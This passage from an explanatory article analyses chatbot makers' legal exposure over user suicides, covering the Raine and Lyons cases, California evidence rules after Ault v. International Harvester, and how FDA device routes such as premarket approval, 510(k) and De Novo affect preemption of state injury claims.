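Doing little also carries legal risk. OpenAI's hundred referrals have not ended the Raine case, and a jury could decide that a company able to alert a parent should have done so. California's evidence rules strengthen that argument. Courts usually keep juries from hearing about safety improvements made after an accident, so that defendants aren't punished for making them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability. Families in the coordinated cases could therefore try to use Trusted Contact, launched in May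 2026, as evidence that a safer design was possible in 2025. Federal courts exclude such evidence in design cases, so OpenAI might be better protected in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a suit over another user's suicide that a federal judge refused to pause in April 2026.

The current lawsuits probably push large companies to do more when users explicitly say they are suicidal, because a death may lead to another. They do little for a user who can't sleep and needs a therapist, because a company faces almost no risk from a referral list that doesn't get the user into care.

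### Whether device approval would block lawsuits

A chatbot company might accept regulation as a medical device if it brought protection from lawsuits. Federal law bars states from imposing device requirements that differ from the FDA's, and a jury's finding that a design was unsafe can count as such a requirement, so the law can block lawsuits. The protection varies with the device's regulatory route to market.

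| Route | Does it block state injury claims? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval (class III) | Mostly | The FDA reviewed this design and its warnings, so only claims that match federal requirements survive |
| 510(k) clearance | Generally not | The FDA compared the device with an older one and set few requirements of its own |
| De Novo | Unsettled | It depends on how specific the FDA's special controls are |
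| Exempt class I device | Generally not | Only general rules apply |
| Enforcement discretion, or not a device | No | The FDA has imposed no specific requirement |

The top row comes from *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), about a catheter that burst in a patient's artery, and the second from *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), about a failed pacemaker lead. Courts have decided far fewer cases about devices that took the De Novo route, which a triage chatbot would most likely take. The closest guide may be *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), in which an appeals court blocked a claim that a tampon maker's warnings were inadequate because the FDA had prescribed what they should cover. If the FDA told chatbot makers exactly which warning to show a suicidal user, a company that complied might have the same defence against a claim about the warning, but not against a claim that its model failed to detect that the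 user was suicidal.

Premarket approval would protect a company much better, but it is the least suited to a chatbot because the maker needs the FDA's permission for changes that affect safety or effectiveness. A company that released a new model without that permission would lose the protection for that version. The protection would also cover only the device. It would not protect a reviewer who forgot to send an alert or a therapist who committed malpractice, and it probably wouldn't stop the states' claims that OpenAI's advertising was false.

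Weaker forms of authorisation could still help a defendant at trial. Texas, for example, presumes that a product is not defective if it complied with mandatory federal safety standards governing the risk, though a plaintiff can rebut this by showing that the standards were inadequate. A chatbot under enforcement discretion has no such standard to meet, so the presumption does not apply.
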